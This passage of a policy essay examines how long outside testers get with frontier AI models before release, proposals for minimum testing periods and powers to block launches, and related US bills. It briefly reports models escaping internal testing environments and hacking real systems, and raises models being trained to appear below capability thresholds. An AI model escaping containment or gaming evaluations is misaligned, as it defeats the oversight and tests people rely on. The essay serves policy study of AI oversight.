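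The example is simplified. Experts could start reading before the last run finishes, and faster runs would also speed up elicitation a little. But the example leaves out a human trial, which could add several weeks.

### How long testers have had

Few access windows are public. The table gives the best-documented ones, along with some important tests for which nobody has disclosed the length.

| Model and release | Tester | Government or private | Access before release |
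|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Government | Not disclosed |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Government | Not disclosed |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Private | 15 days |
| o3, April 2025 | US AISI and UK AISI | Government | Not disclosed; at most 3 weeks at a stretch |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | Not specified | 1 week |
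| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 preview | Unnamed evaluator | Not disclosed | 3 to 5 weeks, but an earlier version was already public |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Government | 1 week or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Private | 1 week or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Government | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unnamed government organisations | Government | Not disclosed |
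| Claude Fable 5 cyber safeguards, June 2026 | UK AISI | Government | Not disclosed; published findings cover about 2 days |

The figures for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 come from Charnock and colleagues, who write "1 week" in their main text but "less than a week" for Sonnet 4.5 in a footnote.

Apart from the Gemini case, no known testing window was long enough for the 17-day test in the example. METR's 15 calendar days contain 10 or 11 business days, and a one-week window contains 5. Government testers don't appear to have had more time than private ones, though there are too few cases to compare them properly.

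The table may make the institutes' position look worse than it was. UK AISI worked on prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025, so its staff already knew much of what they were testing when GPT-5 arrived. The disclosed testing windows may also be unusual, since a developer or tester can choose whether to disclose one.

### The periods that others propose

The most specific official figure is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most kinds of serious risk and most kinds of test. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

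Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code's wording is weaker. A company that gave testers 12 days could argue that a simple or familiar test did not need more time. The Code also lets companies skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be acceptable, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can question the model, including a version without safeguards, and receive basic information about it. The middle level adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and the highest adds access to the model's internal workings. Testers would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more than 20 at the highest. The shared minimum for the first two is odd, because Charnock and colleagues also note that testers usually need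 more time to use deeper access. They conclude that no company seems to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception, since its five weeks would include 25 business days.

The AI Security Institute has proposed three tiers of testing of different lengths. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. If they find something worrying, standard tests follow, which involve more manual work and take another one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. A model that went through all three tiers would need roughly five to seven weeks if "several" means three, though some of the work could overlap. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and did not yet know how often the light tests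 would miss a danger that the slower ones would catch.

Twenty business days, or four weeks, would cover the first report in the invented example with 3 days to spare, but not the repairs and retest. The 30 days in President Trump's June order include 20 to 22 business days, so a developer that gave the government the full period would roughly match the European figure. But the order's 30 days are a maximum, while the Code's 20 business days are a minimum.

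### The case for a guaranteed minimum

The argument for making developers give testers a minimum period has three premises:

1. Testers who have only a few days will often miss serious problems that they would find in a few weeks.
2. Finding those problems before launch is worth substantially more than finding them afterwards.
3. Left to themselves, developers will often allow too little time, because each extra day costs them sales while their competitors carry on.

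There is good evidence that short tests miss things. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. This fits METR's experience with o1 and CAISI's with ChatGPT agent, where the first attempt gave misleadingly reassuring results.

Finding problems before launch matters most for downloadable models, which a developer can't recall, and less for a product like ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within a business day.

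The few known testing periods suggest that companies allow less time than testers want. A company that waits voluntarily loses ground to rivals, and a common minimum would remove most of that disadvantage.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thinks waiting for tests would delay launches far too much. In August 2026 he attacked proposals for an industry body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would "get lined up in a queue". He said aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products and that China would win if AI companies had to wait in the same way. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty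 of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The effect of a four-week wait on competition is easy to overstate. If a company launches a model every three months and each one has to wait four weeks, every launch comes four weeks later, but launches are still three months apart as long as work on the next model continues. The company loses four weeks in total to an exempt rival, however many models it launches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Four weeks would be about 15% of a six-month lead and 8% of a twelve-month one. Some of that time would also overlap with the developer's own preparations for launch.

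Sacks has a better point about queues, because their length depends on how many staff the agency has. OpenAI and Anthropic released six major models or products in about 26 weeks between April and September 2025. A single team that spent four weeks testing each one would have been busy for 24 of those weeks, without testing anything from Google, Microsoft or xAI. A guaranteed minimum testing time would therefore need a maximum too, so that a launch could go ahead if the agency hadn't finished by a set date. Lighter tests for minor updates would also save staff time, as would licensed private testers, provided that the developer didn't choose the most lenient one.

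Developers are also short of staff. Charnock and colleagues note that supporting testers takes time from employees who may have no experience doing it. They suggest standard terms and a single contact person, both of which companies in other industries use. These measures seem inexpensive compared with training a frontier model.

Late changes to the model are harder to handle. A developer may still be improving the model during the four weeks of testing. If every change restarted the four weeks, developers would have to freeze the model early, and they would have a reason not to fix problems the testers found. A workable rule would exempt safety repairs and restart the period only for a material gain in ability. Developers could check for such a gain with a short set of comparison tests, much as Google did before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. Short tests can miss a gain, but they are better than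 assuming that nothing changed.

Another objection is that testers' access creates security risks. A tester with a helpful-only model could use it to plan an attack, and one who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording who connects, giving testers temporary accounts and using non-disclosure agreements. Such records could conflict with testers' wish to keep their questions private. Under the Code, companies should not store or analyse the content of test runs without the testers' permission, but they can still record who connects.

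Most of these objections concern how to write the rule, and none is a strong reason to give testers only a week. The case for a minimum of around 20 business days for major new models is fairly good, as long as testers have a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

### Whether anyone should be able to hold a release

A minimum testing period would not stop a developer from waiting 20 days, reading an alarming report and launching anyway. Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay for mandatory technical testing of frontier models, under rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. He wrote that models that fell short should have their release "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department effectively reversed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

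The case for such a power needs stronger premises than the case for a minimum period:

1. A developer may know of a serious danger and still decide to launch.
2. Much of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company.
3. Testers can identify at least some dangers reliably enough to justify making a developer wait.
4. Officials would use the power for that purpose and not for others.

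There is no clear public example of a developer launching a model it believed was seriously dangerous. When Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet and Fable, UK AISI had already found ways past the safeguards of both, but the company had some reason to think that each release added little to the existing risk. The autumn delays also suggest that companies sometimes hold back. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek article, reports Amodei's answer that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. That is a reasonable argument for a rule even if most companies behave well. It is also hard to dispute that a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly hurt people who had no part in the decision to launch.

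Whether the tests are reliable enough is more debatable. The AI Security Institute considered the science too immature to certify a system as safe, and in the 2024 tests a model's score could change a good deal with the testers' methods. But blocking a release requires different evidence from certifying a model as safe. Testers who get a model to carry out a complete attack have shown that it can, even though failing to find a dangerous ability would have taught them little about whether it exists. A power to hold releases would therefore be easier to justify if it depended on a demonstrated danger and not on a low score or an unfinished test.

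A rule that blocks a launch when testers demonstrate a danger still needs a threshold, such as how far the danger exceeds that of existing models. If every jailbreak counted, the rule would block every launch. Testers might also need more time. Charnock and colleagues suggest their highest level of access, which includes more than 20 business days, when the decision to deploy depends on the test. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with that level of access.

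Political misuse is the most serious objection. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network of people and organisations tied to Anthropic.

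Hot Air's claim is exaggerated because government agencies could do the testing. But any scheme with licensed private testers would need rules on who funds them. Le Pogam's worry about officials has more evidence to support it, including the removal of CAISI's director and the infighting over Fable.

The usual reply is that a proper law would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, because it could require a written threshold, a published reason, a time limit and a quick appeal to a court. Amodei's November proposal would make the power to block a release "subject to a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air. This reply is weak unless Congress also restricts export controls, which officials could still use if they found the new process inconvenient.

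A government can stop a company from selling a model in its territory, but it can't easily stop people from downloading one from abroad. If an equally dangerous model is already available, holding back a domestic one achieves very little and deprives local defenders of a useful tool. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6. If the domestic model is well ahead, a few weeks' delay gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. The power to delay a launch would therefore be most useful for the few models that are clearly more capable than those available elsewhere, and it would become less useful as foreign developers catch up.

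The case for a power to hold releases is weaker than the case for a minimum period, mainly because it depends on trusting officials whose record in 2026 was poor. A narrow version may still be worthwhile if it covers only demonstrated dangers beyond those of existing models, has a short time limit, and allows an appeal.

### Dangers that begin before launch

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the danger starts when the public gets the model. That is mostly right for misuse by outsiders, but a model can be dangerous before release if it acts against its operators' wishes while employees are using it, or if it speeds up the development of its successors before anyone outside the company has examined it. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model.

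Anthropic's staff were widely using an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, so a government test in the last week before the announcement would have come after five weeks of internal use. Delaying public launches would not have prevented the incidents Johnson notes from summer 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

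The obvious remedy is to test earlier. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training first exceeds the best existing one on general benchmarks. These tests would add to the pre-launch test rather than replace it, so they would need more staff. Making developers wait for results before using a model internally would also slow their research, which a wait before launch does not do.

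Another option is to place evaluators inside the company. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". These evaluators don't lose days to a handover and can see how staff use a model before it has a launch date. But they may find it harder to stay independent of colleagues they see every day, and a government would still have to decide what to do with their warnings.

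### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or private organisations that they license would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block a release or internal use.
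- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- **A speed limit:** companies would wait before using a powerful new model to help develop later ones.
- **Pacing:** the law would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety and security.

*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives 60 to 90 days as a possible waiting period under the speed limit. An agency could extend that period, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. Such a wait applies to research, not sales, so it would not directly delay a public launch. It could still add more delay than a pre-launch test, because it falls within the development cycle. A company that relied on each new model to build the next would lose those 60 to 90 days with every generation.

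Amodei described two ways to pace development. One would limit the computing power companies spend on AI research. The other would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up. He was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer, Johnson reports. Companies could shorten a pause by improving their safeguards, but doing so would not loosen a fixed computing limit. CAISSI could decide when to impose a pause if Congress gave it the power.

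A vague threshold would give officials the broad discretion that Le Pogam fears. But if the threshold were a score on a known test, companies could train their models to stay, or appear to stay, just below it.

Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some critics think he is too cautious about regulation. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by renewing his call for the ban. Under a ban, the length of pre-launch testing would hardly matter for the models these critics fear most, because companies couldn't build them.

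### The bills on the American testing centre

The bills in Congress that dealt directly with CAISSI were much more modest, at least in the summer of 2026. Transformer describes two, both from when the centre was still called CAISI.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The $15 million the centre had that year included half of a two-year $10 million loan, which probably explains the Associated Press's lower figure. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST.

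Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this bill the centre could do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The centre might test more models on time, but the bill, as Transformer describes it, would not require developers to supply them.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted but not yet introduced, would go further by authorising $100 million for the centre, more than UK AISI's budget, and moving it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit models, which could ease the shortage of testers. Most Democrats objected to a provision overriding state laws, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. According to InfoCom, Amodei instead wants federal law to set minimum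 standards that states may exceed.

Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' House leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. Democrats have since won control of Congress. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Even the Great American AI Act, the more ambitious of the two bills, would leave the decision to launch with the frontier company, which would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.
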